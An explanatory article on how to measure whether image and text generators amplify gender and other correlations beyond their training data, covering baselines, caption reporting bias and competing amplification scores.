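# Measuring whether conditional generators amplify correlations in their training data beyond what the prompt asks

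## What it means for a generator to amplify a correlation

Text-to-image models sometimes produce images that are more skewed than the captioned images they were trained on, which researchers call bias amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives a standard example. It compares the output of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, with LAION, the collection of web images and captions it was trained on. Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the images the model generates when prompted for an engineer.

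The comparison misleadingly suggests that the model has made an existing imbalance much worse, because of which training images are included. Seshadri and colleagues present the comparison mainly to criticize it, but the figures have been repeated more widely than the correction. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey from April 2026, still gives them as its illustration of amplification. Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of measuring such an excess in 2017 for models that label images, before these generators existed, and it applies to text as well as pictures.

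### What the prompt settles and what it leaves open

A conditional generator is a model that produces an image or text from an input such as a prompt, caption or class label. Requested content is whatever the prompt states or plainly implies, and the remaining attributes of the output are open attributes. For example, "a photo of an engineer" specifies an engineer but not the engineer's gender, age, clothes or surroundings, which the generator must still fill in. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image model, also describes the task as depicting the prompt's details accurately and filling in whatever the prompt leaves ambiguous but a finished picture has to make concrete.

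If a prompt asks for a red car and the model produces a blue one, a single image is enough to show the error. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses a separate term, "attribute hallucination", for attributes that the prompt didn't ask for, such as a doctor who is consistently male or a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. The term seems harsh for any single picture, since a cake has to be some colour. The problem is the repetition, which only shows up over many samples. Amplification is likewise a property of a distribution of outputs, so it can't be seen in a single image.

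### How the two kinds of generator produce a sample

Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe two processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process adds random noise to a training image, a little at a time, until only noise remains. A neural network, which also receives the caption, learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise, uses the network's estimate to remove some of it, and repeats. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt yields a whole spread of outputs. Samplers commonly add guidance, a method that pushes the output towards the prompt and away from what the model would produce unprompted. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler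 combines them by a rule that Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, set out:

guided prediction = prompted prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

The number *w* sets the strength. A higher value typically makes the output follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 denoising steps per image and trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the network's internal activations partway through. Some questions were about requested content, and others were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". Accuracy on requested content stayed roughly level from step 6 to step 21, while accuracy on open details tended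 to rise. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while accuracy on clothing, hair and colour improved much more over the later steps. This fits a process in which open details are settled gradually during sampling.

Given a prompt and the text it has produced so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), draws one, appends it and repeats. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over whole texts. To study an attribute, such as the gender of an engineer in a story, one sorts the texts into classes by that attribute and adds up the probability in each class. A setting called temperature changes the draw. According to the formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), the sampler raises each probability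 to the power 1/*t* and rescales, so that *t* = 1 reproduces the learned distribution and *t* = 0 always selects the most probable token. If "she" has a probability of 25% and "he" 75%, then at *t* = 0.5 the squared probabilities are 0.0625 and 0.5625, which rescale to 10% and 90%. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only sharpen or flatten preferences the model already has.

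The division between pictures and text is loose. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that diffusion also works for text, and that the first commercial versions were appearing at the time of writing.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Take the share of women among pictures of engineers. At least four different numbers could answer to that description.

When a prompt asks for images of engineers, the share of women can refer to several quantities. The first is the share the user wants. Someone illustrating a history of bridge-building may want the historical share, someone designing a careers brochure may want half, and many users will have no view. The conditional rate is the share of women among the training examples that match the prompt, while the overall rate is their share in all the training data. The share of women among actual engineers may differ from their share among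 photographs of engineers on the web. The output rate is the share of women among the images the model generates.

Published audits often compare the output rate with something other than the training data. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four prompts that don't specify gender, such as "a person" and "someone". An automatic classifier labelled 93.7% of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women, against 29.4% for GPT Image 1.5. The rate for GPT Image 1.5 varied widely by prompt, with women in 0.8% of images for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". These results don't measure amplification, because Balestrio treats both systems as black boxes and has no training rate to compare them with. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions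 and tested that figure against an even split, which some people might want as a standard but which is also not based on the training data.

Comparison with the world's rate has the same limitation. Roos and colleagues argue that it cannot distinguish a model that amplified a bias from one that merely replicated it. The distinction matters in practice because replication calls for work on the data, rather than on training or sampling as amplification does. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias of the data as *P*(data) − *P*(ideal) and the bias of the output as *P*(generated) − *P*(ideal). Subtracting the first from the second cancels the ideal and leaves *P*(generated) − *P*(data). People who disagree about how many engineers in pictures ought to be women can therefore still agree on how far the model moved from its data.

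Amplification is measured against a baseline, the distribution to which the output is compared. In most of what follows, the baseline comes from training data. For an attribute with two values, skew is the distance from an even split. Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the baseline in the same direction, and de-amplification means that it is less skewed. Inherited skew is skew that the model reproduces from its data without increasing it. If the baseline is 25% women, an output of 10% is amplification, 35% is de-amplification, and 25% is inherited skew. An output of 80% does not fit any of these definitions well because the skew has changed direction, and Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations where this happened.

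Skew inherited from the training data can still be harmful. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) observe in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a classifier with perfect accuracy has zero amplification by construction, however unequal its data. They consider this a strength, because avoiding amplification doesn't conflict with accuracy, but also a limitation, because the measure treats correlations in the data as the correct target.

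### Two senses of "falling back on a training prior"

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing changes in skew. A fall from 50% to 35% leaves a common outcome common, while a fall from 16% to 1% nearly abolishes it, though both are 15 points. Odds help here. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, with zero at an even split. A rate of 25% has odds of 1/3 and log-odds of −1.10; a rate of 10% has odds of 1/9 and log-odds of −2.20. On this scale the apparent change in the engineer example is a doubling. (That is why a temperature of 0.5 took "she" from 25% to 10%: with two candidates, temperature divides the log-odds by *t*.)

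When a generator produces something stereotyped, people often say that it "fell back on its training prior," a phrase that covers two different failures.

A generator's output can drift towards what is common overall and neglect the prompt. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case from GPT-4, now an old model, using a simple cipher in which the ciphertext fully determined the answer. GPT-4 decoded messages with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

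A generator can also amplify a correlation by exaggerating the association between prompt and attribute. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model of human stereotyping in which people overweight whatever distinguishes a group from a comparison group. Its formula for the believed average of a group is (1 + γ) × the group's true average − γ × the other group's true average. If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, then γ = 0.25 gives a believed Republican average of 5.5. When Jeoung and colleagues asked language models to place the two American parties on survey questions, the models tended to put them further apart than the parties' supporters had placed themselves, and to exaggerate more than human respondents did.

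One can put both failures on a single line by moving the formula to log-odds and using the overall rate as the comparison:

output = conditional + γ × (conditional − overall)

The generator exaggerates the association when γ is positive and weakens it when γ is negative, and at γ = −1 the prompt has no effect. The table works through two cases. The 45% is an illustrative assumption. The red-hair figures are those Jeoung and colleagues cite for real populations (10% of people of Irish descent, under 2% of people worldwide), used here as if they were training rates.

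| Prompt and attribute | Overall rate | Conditional rate | Output if it drifts halfway to the overall rate (γ = −0.5) | Output if it doubles the association (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: woman | 45% | 25% | 34% | 12% |
| Person of Irish descent: red hair | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The two failures push in opposite directions in each row. For engineers, drift makes the output more balanced and exaggeration makes it more male, so only exaggeration counts as amplification. For red hair, drift counts as amplification by the definition above, because it makes a rare attribute rarer. A generator that exaggerates by giving red hair to 38% of Irish people counts as de-amplifying, because 38% is closer to an even split than 10% is, even though most people would call that output a caricature. Knowing that a generator fell back on its prior therefore doesn't show whether its output became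 more or less skewed, and measuring skew alone doesn't show which failure produced the output.

The formula has the same form as the guidance rule, which also starts from the prompted prediction and moves further away from the unprompted one. This resemblance is a reason to suspect that guidance causes exaggeration, but not evidence that it does.

### Why a well-fitted model should not amplify

Seshadri and colleagues pose the underlying puzzle: if models learn to fit their training data, why would they intensify the biases in it?

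Amplification is puzzling because cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models, penalizes it. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the texts matching some prompt are about women, and that the model assigns this outcome a probability *q*. Its average loss on the attribute is −*r* ln *q* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* = *r*. With *r* at 25%, the loss is about 0.56 for a model that also assigns 25%, and about 0.65 for one that assigns 10%. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining should correct systematic errors in a model's confidence in its answers, because a simple adjustment would lower the loss. They found that base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered questions directly, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also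 treats calibration as a natural consequence of cross-entropy and reprints results in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Both results concern whether answers are correct, so they support the point about attributes the prompt leaves open only by analogy.

Diffusion models have a different objective, but a network that learned the reverse process exactly would also recover the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close to testing this by training image models without prompts or guidance and comparing 10,000 generated images with held-out data. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the average shift for attributes with a clear dividing line was as low as 0.71 percentage points. It was at least 3.25 points for attributes without a clear dividing line, and was sensitive to the classifier used to label them.

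For the argument to hold, the model must be accurate and its output must be a fair draw from what it learned. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of indistinguishable photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them labelled as nurses and one-third as doctors. A model that learns these proportions perfectly but always gives the most probable label will label every photograph "nurse". A model that samples from the same learned probabilities will give that label two-thirds of the time. Taori and Hashimoto show that if the learned conditional distribution is within a distance δ of the true one, sampled outputs are guaranteed to stay within δ of the data on any measure of bias that takes values between 0 and 1. This guarantee does not extend to models that always give the most probable label.

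A model that fitted its data perfectly and sampled from the distribution it learned would not amplify correlations, but real models do neither exactly. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyze recommendation systems theoretically and argue that the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can magnify small differences in frequency even after proper training on historical records. It is unclear how far this applies to images or open-ended text. When a measurement shows amplification, either the model fitted its data imperfectly, it did not sample exactly from what it learned, or the baseline was not the distribution the prompt called for.

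## Choosing the distribution to compare the output with

A model can appear to amplify a skew because the researcher chose the wrong baseline. A researcher who takes the baseline from the training data still has to decide which examples to count. For a prompt about an engineer, these could be all images whose captions contain the word "engineer", or only those whose captions read like the prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues moved from the first count to something close to the second, the average amplification they measured fell by about two thirds.

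### What each baseline is good for

Four baselines are common, and they suit different questions. Comparing the output with every training example that contains a given word tests whether the output is more skewed than the pictures the model saw under that word. Comparing it only with training examples worded like the prompt tests whether the model adds skew to what it learned for requests of this kind. Labour or survey statistics help to judge whether the pictures resemble the world, and an even split helps to judge whether groups appear equally often.

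For scientists, the share of women in the labour force is well above the share in the training images. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, take a figure of 48% women from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 33.4% of the LAION images they sampled for the word "scientist", and in 23% to 29% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. The generated share is 19 to 25 percentage points below the labour-force figure, but about 15 of those points are already present in the training images, which leaves a gap of only 4 to 10 points between the training images and the output.

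Labour statistics are also hard to match to prompts, because a prompt rarely corresponds to one official category. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and found that the models under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Their comparison figure for "cleaner", 46% women, is a weighted average of janitors (about 29%) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in the generated images, which is below the share in either category, but the size of the gap depends on which category is used. "Scientist" likewise covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are.

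Gupta and Brown call the difference an "amplification gap", but it includes cases where the model reverses the skew. Social workers, for example, are 82% women in the workforce but 22% women in the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gupta and Brown also report that at least 76% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men, whereas Seshadri and colleagues had earlier found that 58% to 87% were women, using different prompts and a different gender classifier. A disagreement this large makes it hard to attribute either result to the model alone.

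### Stable Diffusion against its own training images

Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both trained on the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. For each of 62 occupations, from mechanic to dietitian, they drew 500 random training examples whose captions contained the occupation's name. They also generated 500 images per occupation for each of four prompts: for the person's face, a portrait photo, the person smiling, and the person at work.

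A face detector kept only images with a single face. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, then labelled each person as a man or a woman, and the researchers dropped images where its confidence was below 90%. They treated training images and generated images in the same way. The score for an occupation is

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. For mechanics, *T* is 17.6, and *G* is 1.6 when the prompt asks Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a face. The distances from an even split are 48.4 and 32.4, so the score is 16 points. (The absolute values bias the estimate when rates are near 50% and samples are small.) The researchers averaged the score over occupations and then over prompts.

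| Training images in the baseline | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average, version 1.4 | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions nearest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
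| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The four prompt columns are for version 1.4. (In the last row they average 4.24, slightly below the 4.35 that the paper reports.)

The prompts don't indicate gender, but 59.5% of the captions do, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Dropping those captions left about 202 of the 500 examples per occupation and lowered the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66.

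Captions also differ from prompts in subject matter. A random sample of captions for "president" includes the heads of Planned Parenthood and of a local business association, but the model mostly drew heads of state, often American ones. The researchers therefore replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest to the prompt, as measured by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, and amplification fell to 6.76 points. Applying both restrictions lowered it further, to 4.35 points.

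Seshadri and colleagues then reversed the procedure, keeping the original random sample of training examples and using its captions as prompts, with ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the model's tendency to amplify, because many of the captions explicitly ask for a gender. The generated images matched the stated gender in 98.41% of those cases, which left little room for amplification. Among captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points, a better measure of amplification when the prompt leaves gender open. Even this group may include captions whose other details imply a gender, such as one about a muscular, bearded athlete.

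The model could have scored well by memorising the captions. To check, the researchers prompted it with GPT-3.5 paraphrases of them. The averages were 0.69 points overall and 2.49 for captions without gender words, so memorised wording doesn't explain much of the drop.

With both restrictions in place, one-sample t-tests found that the remaining amplification was significant for the portrait prompt (8.72 points) and the at-work prompt (4.05), but not for the face prompt (1.11) or the smiling prompt (3.06). The smaller averages of 0.68 and 2.05 were also significant, presumably because most occupations showed little change in those cases, which makes a small average easier to detect. The non-significant result for the smiling prompt is therefore weak evidence that it causes no amplification.

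The averages also omit some of the largest departures from the data, because they leave out occupations whose skew changed direction between the training images and the generated ones. Nine of the 62 occupations switched for all four prompts in version 1.4. Women made up 65.2% of the training images for "supervisor" but between 5% and 18% of the generated ones. For "assistant", the share of women rose from 44.6% to between 56% and 76%. An account of how the model departs from its data would have to include these shifts, whether or not they are called amplification.

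### Why a neutral prompt resembles a more skewed part of the data

Excluding gendered captions matters because of reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is expected. In the LAION sample, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A photo agency may well write "female mechanic" to help customers find the picture, but see no need to write "male mechanic".

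The effect on the baseline follows from simple arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of women's captions that state gender and *m* the share of men's captions that do. Then

odds of a woman in neutral captions = odds of a woman in all captions × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *m*)

For mechanics, a rate of 17.6% means odds of 0.214. Multiplying by 0.32/0.70 gives odds of 0.098, or about 9% women. Against that baseline, the amplification for the face prompt falls from 16 points to about 7 points. If caption writers mentioned gender equally often for both groups, the two shares would be equal and the exclusion would not change the baseline.

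Caption writers tend to mention a woman's gender less often in occupations where women are more common, though the relationship is loose. Seshadri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.458 between the percentage of women in an occupation's training images and the percentage of those women's captions that state their gender.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of omission to a normal habit of conversation, in which people try to be informative without saying more than the listener needs. For example, "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", and "green banana" is more likely than "yellow banana". They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION captions describe how things are positioned relative to each other, and another 0.1% mention what is absent. They also found these omissions in captions written by language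 models, and argue that collecting more data of the same kind won't remove them. They studied reasoning about images, not gender, so their work is evidence of the general habit but doesn't show how strong it is for occupations.

Reporting bias is another reason to take the baseline from the images rather than the captions. Among mechanics whose captions state a gender, about 33% are women, nearly twice the rate in the images. One difficulty with corpus baselines for language models is that a text corpus has no images to check against.

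Seshadri and colleagues compare their result to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. In the preprint version of their engineer example, women appear in 40% of the images whose captions state gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The overall rate is 25%, which implies that the two groups are equally large. A model that reproduced both groups perfectly would draw 10% women for a neutral prompt. Comparing that 10% with the overall 25% would suggest 15 percentage points of amplification, although the model amplified nothing in either group. The comparison is misleading because the 25% includes both kinds of caption, while neutral prompts resemble only the captions that don't state gender.

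However, the detailed results for engineers fit the argument less neatly than the example suggests. The per-occupation results list 20.6% women in the training images for engineers. Across two model versions and four prompts, women made up at most 2.6% of the generated engineers in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was the face prompt in version 1.5, at 10.6%. If about 10% is the right baseline for neutral captions, then the models did amplify the skew for engineers in most of these tests. The correction explains much of the average amplification across occupations, but some amplification remains for engineers, the example that made the argument well known.

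### How far the matching should go

One could object that a researcher who wants to find no amplification can keep narrowing the set of matched training images until its proportion of women equals the model's output. LAION is so large that it probably contains some subset of engineer images with almost any proportion of women. Captions that resemble the prompt might also differ from other captions in ways unrelated to how the model processes them.

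A partial solution is to choose the matching rule from the text alone, without looking at the output rates. Seshadri and colleagues did this, and they measured similarity with a different text model from the one inside Stable Diffusion so that the generator's own associations wouldn't shape its baseline. They acknowledge that any text embedding can have its own biases. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by studying models that take no prompt, but these models have no conditional rate, which is what most users of a text-to-image model would want to know.

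The objection has more force against the figure of 0.68, because using captions as prompts tests whether the model reproduces its data when someone writes exactly as the captioners did. Real users often write shorter, vaguer prompts, and a model could match its data on every caption but still exaggerate correlations when given few details. Seshadri and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to prompt with training captions, and they describe the result as a lower bound on amplification. That seems reasonable for models and prompts like theirs, though it isn't a mathematical bound that holds for every prompt.

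For short prompts, 4.35 points is probably a better estimate than 12.57, which is too high, of what version 1.4 added. The 4.35 figure averages over prompts that behave very differently. Attorneys were 9.4% women under the portrait prompt and 65.1% under the at-work prompt. Matching removed 89% of the apparent amplification for the face prompt but only about half for the portrait prompt. The 8.72 points left over for the portrait prompt may reflect a difference in wording that the method missed, or the model may exaggerate when someone asks for a portrait, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

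Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts, which makes sense if much of the problem comes from the mismatch between the two.

### The same outputs under four baselines

Wang and Russakovsky held a model's output fixed to show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They used FitBERT, a tool that fills in blanks with the language model BERT, on 20 sentence templates and 32 occupations. The templates varied the tense and adjective of "[he/she] is a good [occupation]". For each occupation, they recorded the probability of each pronoun. Their score is the average difference between these probabilities and the baseline, counted as positive when the model strengthens the association and negative when it weakens it.

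| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| Even split between "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| Even split between "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 |
| Pronouns and occupations in English Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The first, third and fourth rows use the same outputs. With correct arithmetic, someone could report either that FitBERT strengthens stereotypes by about 14 percentage points or that it weakens them by about 13, depending on whether they wanted to criticise or defend it.

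The negative score doesn't mean the model is fair, either. FitBERT leans towards "he" in general, which strengthens the association for occupations where men are the majority and weakens it where women are, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. An even split also has no direction to amplify, so to get a score, Wang and Russakovsky had to take the direction for each occupation from an existing dataset of gender stereotypes.

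Only the Wikipedia row compares BERT with part of its training data. It is also the crudest comparison, because the researchers counted how often occupations appeared near gendered words, so "She went to see the doctor" would count towards female doctors. They offered the figure as a demonstration, and the interval around it (±0.031) almost reaches zero. They conclude that the choice of baseline depends on values and on how the model is used. That is right for judging fairness, but measuring amplification still requires a baseline from the training data.

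### How much of the model's skew the data predict

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in about 108 million images. Earlier audits of LAION had mostly covered a subset of the images or only the captions. For each of several thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images whose captions contained the word, kept those showing only women or only men, and used the share showing women to measure skew in the data. They then generated images of the same categories with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 usable images per category, and calculated the share showing women again.

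A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 64% of the variation between categories in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. How often women appear with a word in the data is therefore a good predictor of how often the model will draw them.

*R*² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, so an *R*² of 64% doesn't mean that the model inherited 64% of its skew and amplified the rest. A model that doubled every category's distance from an even split would have an *R*² of 100%, because its output would be perfectly predictable from the data. The unexplained 36% includes sampling noise and indirect associations between words, as well as any amplification.

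The shape of the relationship is more informative. Girrbach and colleagues think it follows an S-shaped curve, in which the model pushes moderate ratios in the data towards the extremes. Reporting bias would bend the curve in the same way as amplification, because their baseline includes every caption that contains the word, gendered or not. They also note that many categories with mostly women in the data still produced mostly men, which resembles the switches that Seshadri and colleagues excluded. Restricting the audit to neutral captions could show how much of the curve remains.

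Another, smaller mismatch is that Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, while Girrbach and colleagues labelled the earlier and smaller LAION-400M, expecting its concepts to have a similar distribution. They also looked at race and ethnicity, but found too few examples of people who weren't white to reach a conclusion.

### When the training data are closed

These comparisons are possible because LAION's makers published its captions and links. Outside researchers can't calculate a conditional rate for a commercial generator if its developer keeps the training data private, so they usually use statistics about the world instead. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, and seven of those 11 have a female majority in US labour data. Three occupations, including florist, had no published figure for 2025. For florists,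 Gupta and Brown had used the 2023 figure for floral designers, which was 65% women.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares images from two closed generators with Finnish occupational statistics. In occupations where women hold 60% to 90% of the jobs, Ideogram drew women in 64.8% of images and DALL·E 3 in 8.9%. The difference matters to anyone choosing between them, but it can't show whether DALL·E 3 amplified its training data. Ideogram's closer match could come from more balanced data or from a deliberate correction by the developer. The comparison also depends on the country used as the baseline, since the same occupation may fall into a different group elsewhere.

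Even Stable Diffusion is only partly open. The versions that Seshadri and colleagues tested use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and CLIP's developer never published its training data, so outsiders can't trace the associations the encoder introduces. LAION stores links rather than images, and many of the links no longer work. Girrbach and colleagues recovered 90.7% of LAION-400M in 2022. Seshadri and colleagues noted that LAION had been public when they wrote their paper but had since been withdrawn.

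When the training data are unavailable, a researcher can use another model's output as the baseline. *DefaultShift* (2026) does this for image generators modified to run faster, comparing each with a reference model. Across 32 occupation prompts, one fast model, Turbo, was more gender-skewed than its reference by 0.070, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.113. Two others showed almost no change, and a fourth was slightly less skewed. This baseline can show that a modification changed the model's default output, but not whether the reference model had already amplified correlations in its training data, so the paper warns against reading the scores as evidence of broad bias amplification.

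## Choosing an amplification score

Two amplification scores can give opposite results even when they are computed from the same baseline and outputs. Wang and Russakovsky built a small example in which a model exaggerates a correlation as much as possible. The oldest amplification score is −0.6, which would normally mean a large reduction, while their score is +0.33. Researchers designed most of these scores for models that label photographs, and some of what they measure has no counterpart in a generator.

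### The original score

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that look at a photograph and predict the person's gender together with the activity or the objects shown. For each activity, they took the gender that appears in more than half of the training images and compared its share there with its share in the model's predictions for new photographs:

BiasAmp-MALS = average over activities of (majority gender's share in the predictions − its share in the training data)

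Later researchers named the score after the initials of the paper's title. If women appear in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the images the model labels as cooking, then cooking contributes +0.18 to the average. The average was 0.050 for imSitu, a dataset of people doing various activities, and 0.036 for the objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Only 45.75% of the activities in imSitu showed any amplification, so a minority with large increases produced the positive average.

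BiasAmp-MALS needs no human labels for the new photographs, so it is easy to adapt to generated images. The absolute-value score that Seshadri and colleagues used gives the same result unless the majority group changes. If men fall from 60% of the training images to 20% of the output, BiasAmp-MALS gives −0.40, while the absolute-value score gives +0.20 because 20% is further from an even split than 60% is.

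### An even split or the overall rate

The counterexample works because BiasAmp-MALS uses an even split to decide which group a label is associated with. It has two groups of different sizes:

| | Negative examples | Positive examples | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| Group 2 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

A positive label is twice as likely in group 2 as in group 1, so the label is correlated with group 2. But group 1 is three times as large and has 30 of the 50 positives, so BiasAmp-MALS tracks group 1 instead. If a model labels everyone in group 1 negative and everyone in group 2 positive, group 1's share of the positives falls from 60% to 0, and the score is −0.6.

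Wang and Russakovsky replace the even split with a comparison to the overall rate:

directional score = average over groups and labels of *s* × (rate in the predictions − rate in the data)

Here *s* is +1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. In the example, group 1 has an *s* of −1 and its positive rate falls from 33% to 0%, while group 2 has an *s* of +1 and its rate rises from 67% to 100%. Each group contributes +0.33, so the average is also +0.33.

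BiasAmp-MALS can score amplification as a reduction in bias, as it did for ovens in COCO. The dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men make up about 71% of the people in it. They make up only 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. BiasAmp-MALS treats ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the model strengthened the association with women by lowering men's share by 10 points, BiasAmp-MALS recorded the change as −0.10.

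BiasAmp-MALS is also a poor fit for attributes with more than two groups, such as ethnicity, because it ignores any group with less than an even share. Wang and Russakovsky describe a model that labels one of three groups correctly, everyone in another negative, and everyone in the last positive. For this model, BiasAmp-MALS is 0 and the newer directional score is 0.18.

Using the overall rate also changes what the score measures. In the earlier red-hair example, the generator that exaggerates scores −28 points on skew and +28 on association, while the one that drifts towards the overall rate scores +5 on skew and −5 on association. BiasAmp-MALS and its relatives measure amplification as defined here, whereas the directional score measures whether the model exaggerates what is distinctive about the prompt. The directional score is therefore better for someone worried about caricature, while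 a skew score is better for someone worried that uncommon kinds of people will disappear from the output.

A weakness of the directional score is that its sign depends on which images the overall rate covers. An occupation with 40% women counts as associated with men if women make up 45% of the comparison images, but as associated with women if they make up 35%. The same change in the output would count as exaggeration in one case and weakening in the other. Researchers should therefore say whether the overall rate comes from all training images of people or only from images of the occupations in the study.

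### Which way the influence runs

The score is called directional because it has two versions. One measures whether a person's gender affects which objects the model reports, and the other measures whether the objects affect which gender it reports.

Keyboards are an example of why this is useful. Men make up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in COCO, but 83% of the people in images where the model predicted a keyboard. The model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of images of men, when the true rate was 0.32%. But when a keyboard was present, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time. The problem therefore seems to lie in the gender predictor, and improving the object detector would probably not fix it.

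Wang and Russakovsky then covered the people in the images and retrained the model. BiasAmp-MALS rose from 0.010 to 0.019, even though the model had less information about gender. The two directional scores explain the increase. The influence of gender on objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005, but the influence of objects on gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had to infer gender from the surroundings.

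Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, apply the same distinction to models that write captions. A model might mention a knife because the image shows a woman, or mention a woman because the image shows a knife. They could test both directions because COCO provides gender labels, object labels and human captions for the same images. Of the ten models they tested that were trained on COCO captions, all weakened the association from gender to objects, but eight strengthened the association from objects to gender. A single undirected score would have combined these opposite results. Their method estimates how likely a sentence is from its object words alone, so it can go wrong if the bias is in other words.

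### Averages that hide changes

BiasAmp-MALS and the directional score both average signed changes, so increases and decreases can cancel out. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) reports a classifier that scored +0.61 percentage points for one attribute and −0.60 for another, with an overall score of about zero. Larger changes also mostly cancelled out on imSitu. In the direction from activity to gender, the signed average was 0.7 points, while the average size of the changes was 11.9 points.

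They propose averaging the sizes instead, and counting combinations of attributes as well as single ones:

multi-attribute score = average over groups and combinations of |rate in the predictions − rate in the data|

In imSitu, unloading and being indoors are each more common among men, but unloading indoors is more common among women, because women are often unloading laundry or dishes. To show that a model can exploit such combinations, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang added white corner pixels to images of handwritten digits. Each pixel was equally common in two groups of digits, but certain pairs of pixels were not. Images with one of these pairs belonged to the same group 80% of the time in the training data and 99% of the time in the predictions. The single-attribute scores were all zero, while the multi-attribute version of BiasAmp-MALS was 9.2 points. An image generator could similarly draw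 the right share of women and the right share of older people but hardly any older women.

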